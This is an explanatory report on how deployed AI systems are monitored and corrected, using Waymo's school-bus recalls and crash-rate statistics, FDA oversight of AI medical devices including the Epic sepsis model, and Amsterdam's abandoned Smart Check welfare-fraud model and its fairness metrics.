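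Waymo's monitoring detected the first known case on 22 September. Engineers found the cause in October, and on 30 October a safety committee decided to send out a correction without waiting for the next scheduled release. Waymo installed it in stages between 5 and 17 November. The company knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions.

A week later, Topka, the head of NHTSA's defects office, emailed Waymo to ask whether it had stopped driving at school times, whether it had a software fix, and whether it planned to file a recall (*School Bus Follow Up Austin*, 2025). Waymo's safety board decided on a recall on 2 December, and the company filed it on 10 December for 3,067 vehicles, all of which already had the new software. This kind of recall puts the cause and the dates on the public record and gives NHTSA a declared remedy to check, without bringing any cars back to a garage.

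The software update soon looked doubtful as a fix. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reported Waymo's claim that the update made its cars better than human drivers at stopping for school buses. But the Austin district told NHTSA of five more incidents in November, after Waymo said it had updated the software. By mid-January 2026 the district had counted 24 incidents, according to School Transportation News, and was still asking Waymo to stay away at school times.

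The software was only partly to blame in one of the January incidents, which the National Transportation Safety Board describes in a preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). On 12 January, an empty Waymo in Austin was the first vehicle to stop for a bus that was picking up children. It then sent a question to a remote assistant in Michigan, asking whether this was a school bus with its signals on. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms.

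In Hoffmann's terms, that mistake was a failure of human oversight, and correcting the software's predictions could not have prevented it. The failure was unusual because the car had behaved correctly until it requested help. Waymo's engineers could change when a car requests such help, what the assistant sees before answering, or whether any answer can override a visible stop arm.

Five other vehicles passed the same bus, and human drivers often do this. School Transportation News reports 24 violations by Waymos in Austin, compared with a little over 7,000 by all drivers. Waymo's share is about a third of one percent, but nobody has published how often Waymos meet stopped buses, so we can't tell from this figure whether they do better or worse than people. Waymo looked at the rates for human drivers before deciding on the recall, and still filed it. That seems right, because a fault in shared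 software affects the whole fleet and one update can correct it everywhere, neither of which is true of human drivers.

On 6 November 2026 NHTSA closed its first evaluation and opened a recall query, an inquiry into whether a recall fixed the problem. The query covers 2,895 vehicles, and NHTSA noted that most of the incidents it had identified happened after the fix was complete, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). Austin's published counts do not show that pattern, because 19 of the 24 violations had come to light by 20 November 2025, so NHTSA must be relying on later incidents or on other cities. Outsiders can't tell which, because the agency has marked the totals as confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026).

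The public counts also differ. Atlanta's schools had recorded six violations according to Claims Journal and nine according to Education Week (2026). In response to the new inquiry, Waymo said it had received no school-bus citations since March. That is encouraging, but schools close for the summer, and a citation requires someone to notice the violation and pursue it.

The inquiry and the Safety Board's investigation were still open at the start of December 2026. No child has been hurt in the school-bus incidents, but in January a Waymo hit a child near a school in Santa Monica, California, causing minor injuries. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reported that Waymo recalled all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles at the end of November for two other faults. Some cars had entered closed freeway lanes, and some had failed to stay stopped when police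 signalled by hand. These are also faults in how a car behaves around other people. Federal officials have been working on safety requirements for that behaviour since at least July, according to Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026).

### What crash rates can prove

A count of crashes means little without the distance driven. The Texas Tribune (2026) found that Travis County, which includes Austin, had 15,872 crashes in 2024. The city recorded two that involved a self-driving car, while NHTSA's data showed fewer than two dozen. Even the larger number is tiny, but there were also very few self-driving cars. A fair comparison needs a rate:

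crashes per million miles = number of crashes ÷ miles driven × 1,000,000

A fleet with 40 injury crashes in 50 million miles has a rate of 0.8 per million miles. The Standing General Order requires companies to report crashes but not how far their fleets have driven, so researchers have to get the mileage elsewhere, often from the company. The published totals also don't form a continuous series, because the 2025 amendment changed which crashes count. NHTSA cautions that the figures in some of its charts add up to more than the number of crashes, partly because several companies may have reported the same crash.

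The human benchmark is harder to get right. Robotaxis mostly drive in cities, so a national average that includes rural highways is a poor match. Human drivers also look safer than they are because they leave many minor crashes unreported, while robotaxi companies have to report most of theirs.

Comparisons with human drivers can also go wrong by confusing crashes with crashed vehicles. If human drivers cover a million miles in total and two of them collide, there is one crash per million miles but two crashed vehicles. A robotaxi fleet's count goes up every time one of its cars is in a collision, so it should be compared with the human rate of crashed vehicles. For two-car collisions, using the crash rate instead would make robotaxis look about twice as dangerous as they are.

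Deaths are the hardest outcome to compare because they are so rare. When a fleet has had none, statisticians use the "rule of three". If deaths happen independently at a true rate of *r* per mile, the chance of seeing none in *n* miles is e^(−rn). The upper 95% confidence bound is the rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

e^(−rn) = 0.05, so rn = −ln(0.05) ≈ 3, and r ≈ 3/n

No deaths in 100 million miles would therefore leave open any rate up to about 3 per 100 million. American roads had 1.26 deaths per 100 million vehicle miles in 2023. To bring the upper bound down to that level, a fleet needs

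n ≈ 3 ÷ (1.26 per 100 million miles) ≈ 238 million miles

without a death. Kalra and Paddock made the same calculation for the RAND Corporation in *Driving to Safety* (2016) and got 275 million, because the death rate they used was lower. A single death would raise the requirement from 238 million miles to about 376 million.

Such distances seemed out of reach when Kalra and Paddock wrote. They pictured a test fleet of 100 cars driving day and night for more than 12 years. If each of the 4,488 vehicles in Waymo's latest recall drove 150 miles a day, they would cover 238 million miles in just under a year. Driving that far without a fatal crash would show only that the robotaxis were probably no deadlier than the average driver.

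The calculation also assumes that deaths are easy to attribute. In January 2025 a speeding car hit several vehicles waiting at a traffic light in San Francisco, including an empty Waymo, and killed someone. Leaving out that crash because the Waymo was blameless would make the comparison unfair unless the researchers also removed blameless drivers from the human figures.

Injuries are common enough to give an answer sooner. In a peer-reviewed 2025 study in *Traffic Injury Prevention*, Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues examined 56.7 million miles that Waymo's cars drove without a human at the wheel through January 2025. They took Waymo's crashes from reports under the Standing General Order and compared them with human crashes on similar roads in the same cities. They counted crashed vehicles and adjusted for injuries missing from police records.

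Waymo had 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians and 82% fewer that injured cyclists. At intersections, it had 96% fewer injury crashes with other vehicles. It also had 85% fewer crashes with a suspected serious injury or a death, but there were so few of these that the 95% confidence interval ran from about 40%, which would still be a large improvement, to 99%.

One obvious criticism is that the researchers work for Waymo. Outsiders can check the crashes against NHTSA's public files, but the company supplies the mileage figures and makes the choices about the benchmark. Another is that ordinary traffic includes drunk drivers and old cars without automatic braking, so beating the average is an undemanding standard.

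A study with the insurer Swiss Re partly answers the point about old cars. Di Lillo, Gode and colleagues (2024) compared insurance claims over 25.3 million Waymo miles with those for recent human-driven models, and found that Waymo's cars had 90% fewer claims for bodily injury and 86% fewer for property damage. Waymo staff worked on this study too. Both studies make it unlikely that Waymo's cars injured people more often than human drivers did on the same streets in those years.

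Neither study covers enough miles to settle the question of deaths. Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University who studies driverless cars, has long pointed out this problem with mileages of this size. At the national rate, 56.7 million miles would produce about 0.7 deaths, so a fleet as deadly as average human traffic would have had a roughly even chance of having none. The mileage also spans many versions of the software, all older than the August 2025 release that caused Waymo's cars to drive past school buses. A good record for earlier versions is evidence about the next one only if the company catches new faults before they reach the road. Crash rates would not have revealed the school-bus fault, since none of those cars hit anyone.

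## Medical devices that use AI

AI incidents in medicine are harder to count than robotaxi crashes because when medical software misses a disease, the patient may just seem to be getting worse. This is true even though device makers have had to report serious harm to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for decades. The FDA decides whether a company may sell a medical device and collects reports about it afterwards.

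*The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices* (Mesko, 2026) reports that the FDA's AI list had 1,614 devices in September, up from 1,451 a year earlier. Most of them help radiologists read scans. None uses generative AI, so the list doesn't include the general chatbots that many people ask about their health.

### Clearance before sale

The FDA sorts devices into three classes by risk. Most AI devices are in the middle class, and their makers usually apply for 510(k) clearance. To get it, the maker has to show that the new device is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on sale, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026). The FDA compares what the two devices are for, how they work and how they perform in tests. Of the 1,247 AI devices listed by July 2025, 1,195 (96%) had been cleared this way, according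 to FDA Law Blog's *FDA's Latest Lists for Digital Health Technologies*.

To get 510(k) clearance, a company that has built software to spot bleeding in brain scans can show that it does the same job about as well as an earlier bleed detector. The company may be able to use stored scans, because clearance does not require a trial on new patients. The earlier device may have been cleared the same way. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* (2026) argues that gaps in the evidence can pass down a chain of similar devices. If nobody showed that the first device helped patients, showing that later ones are equivalent to it doesn't establish that they help patients either.

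Some medical software needs no clearance. Congress excluded certain programs that advise clinicians, as long as the clinician can independently review the basis for the advice. Developers can find it hard to tell whether their software qualifies for this exclusion.

### What the FDA hears after sale

A manufacturer must report to the FDA any death or serious injury that its device may have caused, and any malfunction that would probably cause one if it happened again. It normally has 30 days to report, or five if it must act to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm to the public. The FDA publishes these reports in a database called MAUDE (Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience).

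In *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025) linked 823 cleared AI devices to 943 MAUDE reports from 2010 to 2023. Two products, a machine that identifies microbes and a blood-glucose meter with an app, accounted for 594 of the reports. The researchers attribute more than 98% of reports to fewer than five devices, but in their own breakdown by product code, the top four account for at most about 82%. Even at 82%, MAUDE holds almost no reports about most AI devices.

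The reports also leave out much of the information an investigator would need. None gave the location of the event. The date was missing from 32% of them and the reporter's occupation from 30%, compared with 22% and 13% for medical devices in general. These gaps matter more for AI because a model can work well in one hospital and badly in another.

A reader also can't judge a device by its number of reports. Many of the complaints about the glucose meter resulted from user error, such as using an expired test strip. A remote patient monitoring system had only two reports, but in both it had failed to send an emergency alert to the right person. As with robotaxis, nobody can turn these counts into rates without knowing how often people use each device.

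Only two of the 943 reports were classed as deaths, and neither family's account linked the death to the glucose meter. In another report, a heart test wrongly cleared a patient who later needed an urgent procedure. The company traced the error to one of its analysts but still reported an injury. Babic and colleagues call this a misclassification, which seems too strict. FDA rules list user error among the possible causes of a reportable event, and for the patient, the analyst was part of the test. But Babic and colleagues are right that researchers using the database can't separate human mistakes from software mistakes without reading every report.

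### Errors that no single report can show

MAUDE grew out of rules for hardware such as stents and hip implants. A surgeon can see when a hip implant has cracked, but a model that estimates probabilities can be badly wrong without any one patient's case proving it.

Suppose that software gives a patient an 80% chance of having a disease, and she turns out to be healthy. Babic and colleagues point out that nobody can call this a malfunction, because an 80% chance of disease means a 20% chance of no disease. Now suppose that the software gives the same 80% to 100 patients and only 30 of them are ill. If the estimate were right, the expected number would be

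100 × 0.8 = 80

and, if the cases are independent, chance would typically move it by only about √(100 × 0.8 × 0.2) = 4. The software is plainly wrong, but each of the 70 healthy patients had a result that a good model would sometimes give. Someone has to put the cases together, and a form about one event at one hospital doesn't do that.

A model can also get worse while its code stays the same. In covariate shift, the mix of patients changes, as when a hospital uses a tool on older, thinner people than the developer trained it on. In concept drift, the link between patients' characteristics and the disease changes, so the same readings no longer indicate the same risk. Neither is an "adverse event", so a manufacturer has nowhere to report it.

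Babic and colleagues propose that manufacturers tell the FDA every quarter about significant changes to a device's training data or to the conditions in which people use it. They also propose that manufacturers check whether similar patients get similar results. These measures would help with changes the manufacturer knows about, but they accept that a manufacturer may not know when the patients have changed. It is usually the hospital that finds out who was really ill, so these duties would work much better if hospitals sent manufacturers the outcomes.

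### Recalls and missing clinical tests

Recalls are a second source of evidence. As with Waymo's cars, a recall may mean a correction, and the device can stay in use.

Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025), in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, matched 950 AI devices to the FDA's recall records in November 2024. Companies had recalled 60 of the devices (6.3%), some more than once, for a total of 182 recall events. Diagnostic or measurement errors caused 109 of these. About 43% of the events happened within a year of clearance, roughly double the rate for all 510(k) devices.

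The researchers also checked whether the FDA's public summary for each device described a clinical test, either on past patients' data or in a forward-looking trial. After adjusting for the type of company, the year of clearance and the medical specialty, they found that devices with no reported test had 2.8 times the odds of a recall (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7). Devices made by publicly traded companies had 5.9 times the odds of a recall compared with those from other companies. Lee and colleagues suggest that investors may push such companies to launch early, though a large company may also sell more units and have more staff looking for faults.

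A newer study makes the link between clinical testing and fewer recalls look weaker. Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, followed 903 devices up to August 2024, by which time companies had recalled 43. The raw figures match the earlier study's pattern, as companies recalled 7.8% of devices without a clinical study and 2.6% of those with one. But they also recalled 12.1% of devices that combined software with hardware and 2.1% of stand-alone software, and Lee and colleagues had not adjusted for this difference.

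After accounting for this and other features, Ren and colleagues estimated a typical device's first-year risk of recall at 4.9% without a clinical study (uncertainty range 1.6% to 16.8%) and 3.7% with one (1.2% to 12.7%). Both ranges are wide, and the recall data are only weak evidence for clinical testing before sale. Such testing is still a good idea because it is the most direct way to find out whether a device works on patients.

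Problems with how people used a device stood out more. Reports or safety notices described them for 31 devices, and companies recalled 12 of those devices. This is consistent with the glucose meter and heart test cases, in which the software was only part of the problem.

*Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* (2025) reports an overall recall rate of 5.8% for AI devices, lower than for other 510(k) devices. This could mean that AI devices are safer, but it could equally mean that their errors are harder to notice.

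### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is an extreme reaction to infection that damages the organs, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, which makes the patient-record software used by many American hospitals, released a model to warn of sepsis. The model updated each patient's risk score every 15 minutes, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it.

Epic's information sheet reported an "area under the curve" of 0.76 to 0.83 for its sepsis model. This is the chance that the model gives a higher score to a random patient with sepsis than to a random patient without it. Random guessing would get 0.5, and a perfect model would get 1. In 2021, researchers at the University of Michigan published a test of the model on 38,455 stays at their own hospital in 2018 and 2019. They got 0.63, according to the university's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*.

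The figures below scale the Michigan results down to 1,000 hospital stays to show what they meant on the wards. They count alerts at a score of 6 or higher, which is within Epic's recommended range, according to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*.

| Per 1,000 hospital stays | Alert | No alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis | 22 | 44 | 66 |
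| No sepsis | 159 | 775 | 934 |
| Total | 181 | 819 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of real cases the model catches, here 22 of 66, or 33%. The alert burden is the number of alerts staff have to deal with, here 181, of which 22 (12%) are correct. Staff would have to check about eight patients to find one with sepsis, even if they responded only to the first alert for each patient.

Doctors had already given antibiotics promptly to all but about five of those 22 patients, so staff would have had to work through 181 alerts to reach the few whose treatment the model might have sped up. People who get that many false alarms tend to stop responding to them.

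Epic's developers had identified sepsis from billing codes, which hospitals use inconsistently, and had dated its onset from when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. In effect, they had trained the model to predict the cases that clinicians recognised, at the time they recognised them. The Michigan team used a definition closer to the government's and excluded scores produced after a clinician had acted. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong and that the two sides differed over the definition. But the Michigan definition is the relevant one for a hospital, because a warning is of little use after a doctor has ordered antibiotics.

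Finding this out took a hospital with its own researchers. A nurse whose patient developed sepsis without an alert had no obvious malfunction to report, since any warning system misses some cases. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors* described later research that found the same model did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more people with several illnesses. Even a careful test at one hospital therefore could not have shown how well the model would work at others.

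Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022. It uses a different kind of model, and each hospital can tune it on data from its own past patients. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), some of whom had also worked on the 2021 study, tested it on 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems, including Michigan. The area under the curve was 0.82 to 0.92, and the new version performed better than the old one at every site.

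The new version still raised many false alerts. With the threshold set to catch 60% of cases, between 13% and 26% of alerts were correct. At Michigan, that meant catching about 25 of 41 sepsis cases per 1,000 visits and raising about 160 false alerts. The old model had raised about as many false alerts and caught a third of cases, although the two studies defined sepsis differently and covered different groups of patients. At MetroHealth in Cleveland, the new version caught about 11 of 18 cases with only about 40 false alerts.

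The score needed to catch 60% of cases ranged from 14 at one site to 37 at another, so a hospital that used another's setting could get very different results. Scoring each patient repeatedly adds to the problem. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) reports an area under the curve of 0.86 for whole hospital stays but 0.62 when each score is judged separately, with about 24 false alerts for every true one. Hospitals can silence repeat alerts for some hours, which reduces the number of alerts but doesn't make the remaining ones more accurate.

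Wong and colleagues did not measure whether fewer patients died. They report that in August 2025, three years after the new version came out, more than 100 organisations were still using the original.

### Agreeing on updates in advance

Medical device rules assume that a device changes little after sale, which makes it harder to improve an AI model. A significant change to a cleared device generally requires a new submission, so a developer may put off fixing a known weakness. To address this, the FDA proposed predetermined change control plans in 2019. The developer states in its first application which changes it intends to make and how it will test each one. If the FDA accepts the plan, the developer can make those changes without applying again. Congress gave these plans a legal basis in 2022, and the FDA issued final guidance on their use for AI devices in August 2025.

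A hypothetical program flags collapsed lungs on chest X-rays. It catches 92% of them and raises a false alert on 8% of X-rays without one. When hospitals start buying a new brand of X-ray machine, the program catches only 81% of collapsed lungs on the new machine's images.

Under its plan, the developer may retrain the program on images from new machines. The plan also requires it to test the updated program on X-rays from hospitals that supplied no training data. The developer may release the update only if the program detects at least 90% of collapsed lungs on every brand of machine and gives false alerts on no more than 10% of other X-rays.

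The first retrained version catches 91% on the new machines but raises false alerts on 13%, so it fails. The engineers adjust the threshold and test again on fresh images, because a version could pass by luck if they kept testing on the same ones. This time the program catches 90% on the new machines and raises false alerts on 9%. The developer releases the update, tells the hospitals and changes the labelling as the plan requires. If the developer later wants the program to detect pneumonia too, it has to go back to the FDA, because the plan doesn't cover a new disease.

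Such a plan governs how the developer changes the software, but somebody first has to notice that the program is catching only 81% on the new machines. The developer also runs the test, and the FDA does not review each update before release. However, the FDA has approved the pass mark before the developer knows the result, which makes a failure harder to explain away. Requiring a new application for every fix would also leave patients with the weaker version for longer.

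*From Bench to Bedside* (2025), a law article on regulating medical AI throughout its life, says that the principles for change control plans are "by no means settled". It also cites draft FDA guidance from 2025, under which manufacturers should have a plan for monitoring performance after sale. That kind of monitoring makes a change control plan sensible, because without it the developer may never find the problems it has permission to fix.

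### Monitoring in use in 2026

The FDA has not yet decided how to check AI devices once hospitals are using them. In September 2025 it asked the public for advice on measuring the devices' performance in practice. Congress then ordered it to report on whether it needs new legal powers to do this. According to the Congressional Research Service, some want the FDA to have new powers, while others think its existing ones are enough.

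In October 2025, Harrison.ai, which makes radiology software, asked the FDA to let eligible companies skip 510(k) clearance for certain kinds of software that detect, diagnose or prioritise disease on scans. In exchange, the companies would monitor their products after sale, as Radiology Business' *Radiology artificial intelligence firm asks FDA to exempt certain devices* reported. Harrison.ai argued that the FDA's process was burdensome and unsuited to such fast-changing technology.

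The FDA refused the request on 1 April 2026, citing variable performance, the risk of false results and the limits of monitoring after sale, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *FDA denies exemption request for radiology AI devices*. That was the right decision for now, because MAUDE records so little about most AI devices, and a company can't reasonably replace an existing check with one that nobody has yet shown to work. In September, *CDRH New* (2026), the log of the FDA's device centre, listed another official notice on exempting these kinds of software.

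In August the FDA also published a discussion paper on devices that use generative AI. It suggests testing them partly the way doctors are trained and examined, and monitoring riskier devices more closely after sale. The FDA took comments until 19 October. It also updated the codes that manufacturers use to classify adverse events, but better codes will not help with errors that appear only across many patients.

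Britain's regulator, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), has tried working through such problems with developers before it changes the rules. In its AI Airlock, the regulator and a few companies test AI devices against current regulation to find out where it needs to change. The MHRA accepted four of 36 applicants for the pilot and seven of 51 for the second phase, according to the Datasphere Initiative's *MHRA* (2026). The second phase ran from April 2025 to March 2026, and the products tested included software that writes clinical notes, according to the MHRA's *Advancing AI regulation in healthcare* (2026). That phase also examined predetermined change control plans and what happens when a developer wants to widen a device's use.

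With only seven products to study, the MHRA can examine each one closely and find rules that don't fit before they cause trouble. The FDA couldn't give every applicant that much attention, since it cleared at least 255 radiology AI devices in 2025 alone, according to AuntMinnie's *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments*. But the MHRA can't learn from a few selected products how often AI devices fail in ordinary hospitals. To find that out, Britain too needs hospitals to compare what the software predicted with what happened to the patients.

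## A welfare-fraud model that Amsterdam tested and abandoned

In 2019 the Dutch public learned that the national government had used an algorithm to build risk profiles of people claiming childcare benefits. Over six years, officials wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of fraud, most of them migrants or the children of migrants, and put families into debt. The government resigned over the scandal in 2021.

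Amsterdam began designing its own welfare-fraud model, Smart Check, in 2019 and wanted to show that a city could build a fair one. It tested the model on real welfare applicants in 2023, could not rule out that it discriminated, and never put it into regular use. The fullest account is the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), a joint investigation by Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw.

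### What the model was for

In Amsterdam, a caseworker reads every welfare application and passes the suspicious ones to investigators, who can demand bank records, summon applicants and visit their homes unannounced. Payments may be delayed during an investigation. In more than half of these investigations, the city finds nothing wrong.

Smart Check was meant to take over the caseworker's first screening. The city wanted to open fewer investigations and find a real problem in a larger share of them. Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025) describes the aim as keeping people out of debt, because anyone who receives too much has to pay it back. The city projected that the model would spare up to 125 people from debt collection and save €2.4 million a year.

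The city's data scientists trained the model on 3,400 past investigations. It used 15 inputs, including earlier benefits, assets and the number of addresses an applicant had on file. The scientists left out gender, nationality, age and postcodes, which can stand in for ethnicity. An application that scored above 0.56 went to the investigators. One employee then checked whether the application needed investigating, a second investigated and a third made the decision, according to *Researchworthiness*, the city's entry in the Algorithm Register, a public list of government algorithms.

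The model was an "explainable boosting machine", which adds up separate contributions from the inputs, so staff can see which facts raised an applicant's score. But this doesn't show whether the model makes more mistakes about one group than another.

### Who approved and who objected

The city's data protection officer, the Amsterdam Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte all approved the project. But the Participation Council, an advisory body of up to 15 welfare recipients and advocates, heard from the project team in late 2021 and called on the city to stop the project in March 2022.

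The Participation Council argued that only about 3% of applications were fraudulent, so processing every applicant's personal data to find them was disproportionate. It also objected to using year of birth as a risk factor and to the lack of democratic control, according to the city's project page on Openresearch.amsterdam. The engineers removed age and other variables that could introduce bias, and the project continued. The elected city council heard about the project only in March 2023, when preparations for the live trial were almost complete.

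### Measuring fairness

Before the trial, the data scientists ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Investigators re-examined the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The city then compared groups by their false positive share:

false positive share = people wrongly flagged ÷ everyone in the group

The city chose this measure because needless investigations do harm, and it wanted that harm to fall equally on every group. The first model failed the test. It wrongly flagged 17.68% of applicants without Dutch nationality and 13.70% of those with it, a difference of about 30% in relative terms. People with a non-Western nationality were nearly twice as likely to be wrongly flagged as people with a Western one, and men were 14% more likely than women.

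Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* calculated three other common measures for the same model.

| Measure | What it asks | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical parity | What share of the group does the model flag? | 34.58% | 53.04% |
| False positive share | What share of the group does it wrongly flag? | 13.70% | 17.68% |
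| False positive rate | Among people with nothing to investigate, what share does it flag? | 25.86% | 43.88% |
| False discovery rate | Among people it flags, what share has nothing to investigate? | 39.60% | 33.33% |

Non-Dutch applicants did worse on the first three measures and Dutch applicants on the last, because the two groups had different base rates (the share of people whose applications merited investigation). The figures imply a base rate of about 60% for the non-Dutch applicants in this data and 47% for the Dutch. Those rates depend on investigators' judgement, and the city admitted that its labels were open to interpretation.

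To see the conflict on a smaller scale, suppose groups A and B each have 100 applicants. Serious errors appear in 40 applications in A and 20 in B. In each group, the model catches three-quarters of the errors and wrongly flags 10 people.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Correctly flagged | 30 | 15 |
| Wrongly flagged | 10 | 10 |
| False positive share | 10 ÷ 100 = 10% | 10 ÷ 100 = 10% |
| False discovery rate | 10 ÷ 40 = 25% | 10 ÷ 25 = 40% |
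| False positive rate | 10 ÷ 60 ≈ 17% | 10 ÷ 80 = 12.5% |

This model is perfectly fair by Amsterdam's measure. But a flag is wrong 40% of the time for someone in B and 25% of the time for someone in A, so B's members can complain that they are investigated on weaker grounds. A's members can also complain, because an applicant who made no error is more likely to be investigated in A than in B.

More careful engineering can't remove the conflict. If *p* is the base rate, *s* the share of real errors the model catches and *d* the false discovery rate, then

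false positive share = p × s × d ÷ (1 − d)

When *p* differs between groups, the false positive share can be equal only if *s* or *d* also differs, or if the model makes no false accusations. If the model still wrongly flagged 10 people in B, it would have to flag 30 correctly to bring B's false discovery rate down to 25%, but only 20 people in B made errors. Somebody has to make the political choice of which kind of unfairness matters most.

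### Correcting the first model

The data scientists tried to remove the bias by reweighting the training data. Among past cases that merited investigation, they gave more weight to people with a Western nationality and less to people with a non-Western one. They did the reverse among cases that didn't merit it. The model therefore learned from data in which nationality was less correlated with whether a case merited investigation.

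This worked on the old applications. Western and non-Western applicants had almost the same false positive share, and in internal tests the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers. However, the gap in false discovery rates grew. The model had already been more likely to wrongly flag full-time parents, and that gap grew too. The city had tried to correct only the bias by nationality.

The city also ran the same test on its caseworkers, which few organisations do before adopting a model. The caseworkers were biased in the opposite direction, more often wrongly flagging women and Dutch nationals.

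### The live pilot

The city ran a time-limited pilot in the spring and summer of 2023, in which the model screened every incoming application, nearly 1,600 in total. Unlike in the earlier test, people the model flagged could face a real investigation.

The model was biased again, but in the opposite direction. It was 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than others. It also sent more people to investigators than the caseworkers had, and was hardly any better than them at identifying the applications that needed investigation.

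Nobody has given a good explanation for the reversed bias, but the extra investigations are easier to explain. More than half of the training cases had merited investigation, while caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people. A model trained on such data tends to flag too many people, and Lighthouse Reports thinks a higher threshold could easily have fixed this. The engineers could have noticed and dealt with the mismatch before the pilot.

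Some of the gap may be due to chance. Suppose that 800 men and 800 women applied, and the model wrongly flagged 80 of the men and 98 of the women. Women would then be wrongly flagged 22% more often, but a model that treated both sexes alike would produce a gap at least that large about 15% of the time. These counts are invented, but they show how a few months of applications can be too few to tell whether a model is biased. The city describes the bias analysis as inconclusive on its project page, and Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, said the city could not "definitely" say that the model wasn't discriminating.

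The accounts conflict on accuracy. The project page reports that the model appeared to do better than the old method, with fewer false positives. The journalists' account deserves more weight because they published their data and code, but it also has weaknesses. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* explains that privacy law prevented the city from sharing individual records, so the reporters sent their tests to city officials, who ran them and returned the totals. The city could not fully reproduce some of its earlier results.

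The basis for the comparison with caseworkers is also unclear. The joint article describes a person reviewing each application alongside the model. According to Lighthouse Reports' methodology, however, the model replaced the caseworkers' screening entirely, which would leave no human verdicts on the same applications. If the city had run the model on new applications without using its results, while caseworkers continued screening as before, both would have assessed the same applications and no one would have been investigated because of the model alone.

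### Who could stop it

In early November 2023, Hans de Zwart, a digital-rights researcher who had been advising the city, recommended ending the project. He argued that it risked automating unequal treatment and that nobody had shown it was useful enough to justify the risk. Later that month, Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman responsible for social affairs, told the city council that he had decided to stop the pilot. The city had required that the model not discriminate unintentionally, and he could not be certain that it met this condition. The council agreed in April 2024, after a technical briefing on the evaluation.

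Amsterdam both built and used the model, so an elected official could end it without a court order or a vendor's consent. Ending SyRI, the national government's fraud-detection system, took a lawsuit. In February 2020 a court in The Hague ruled that the law behind SyRI did not strike a fair balance between catching fraud and protecting privacy (*Digital welfare fraud detection and the Dutch SyRI judgment*, 2025). Rotterdam, which had never tested its own welfare-fraud model for bias, suspended it after journalists found that it was biased.

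The city estimates that Smart Check cost about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte. The true figure is uncertain because existing staff did much of the work. The estimated cost is small compared with the projected savings, but Elisabeth IJmker, a Green member of the city council, recalled a colleague suggesting that the money could have paid for more staff to meet people in person.

### Whether the process worked

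Amsterdam arguably acted as a careful deployer should. It set conditions in advance, tested the model against them and gave up a project people had spent years on. De Koning and others on the team thought the city gave up too soon, and wanted about 12 more months to refine the model.

Removing year of birth met one of the Participation Council's complaints, and higher accuracy would have reduced needless investigations. But the council had never asked for a better model, and the city would still have been running every applicant's data through a risk model to find a small number of frauds. De Zwart similarly said that the city had used every tool for responsible AI on "fundamentally a bad idea". He suggested an algorithm to find people who are entitled to welfare and haven't applied.

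Both sides have a point. The testing caught a fault that earlier checks had missed and that would otherwise have affected applicants for years. But it was for elected politicians to decide whether to profile applicants at all, and they should have debated it before the engineers started. IJmker complained that the city council was being informed when it should have been asked.

Stopping the model didn't make the system fair either. Loek Berkers, one of its data scientists, pointed out that the city had gone back to caseworkers whose decisions the city's own analysis had found biased. Anke van der Vliet of the Participation Council agreed that the old process discriminated, and added that her group had always said so.

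### After the pilot

The city promised a report on bias among its caseworkers but had postponed it several times by mid-2025. Groot Wassink wrote to the council around mid-2024 (Gemeente Amsterdam, *Afdoening motie 780 van het lid Veldhuyzen van de Lijst Ahmadi-Veldhuyzen*) that a second employee checks every decision on an application. He also announced a trial that would add random checks to those prompted by suspicion. Adding random checks is a sound way to look for bias, because investigating only the people whom caseworkers suspect reveals nothing about errors among everyone else.

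Complaints are a poor substitute because one person's case can't reveal a pattern, as with errors in medical software. The same letter reports 301 complaints about how welfare staff treated people from 2021 to 2023, while only four complaints since 2020 had the word "discrimination" in their description.

The city discontinued the Participation Council in 2024. Harry Bodaar, a welfare policy adviser who worked on the project, said in 2025 that Amsterdam would not use AI to evaluate welfare applicants again. Amnesty International (2023) had argued that it is almost impossible to build such systems without bias. In June 2026 it called for a ban on risk profiling by governments and an immediate halt to the practice until the ban takes effect (van Trigt, 2026, *Amnesty International*).

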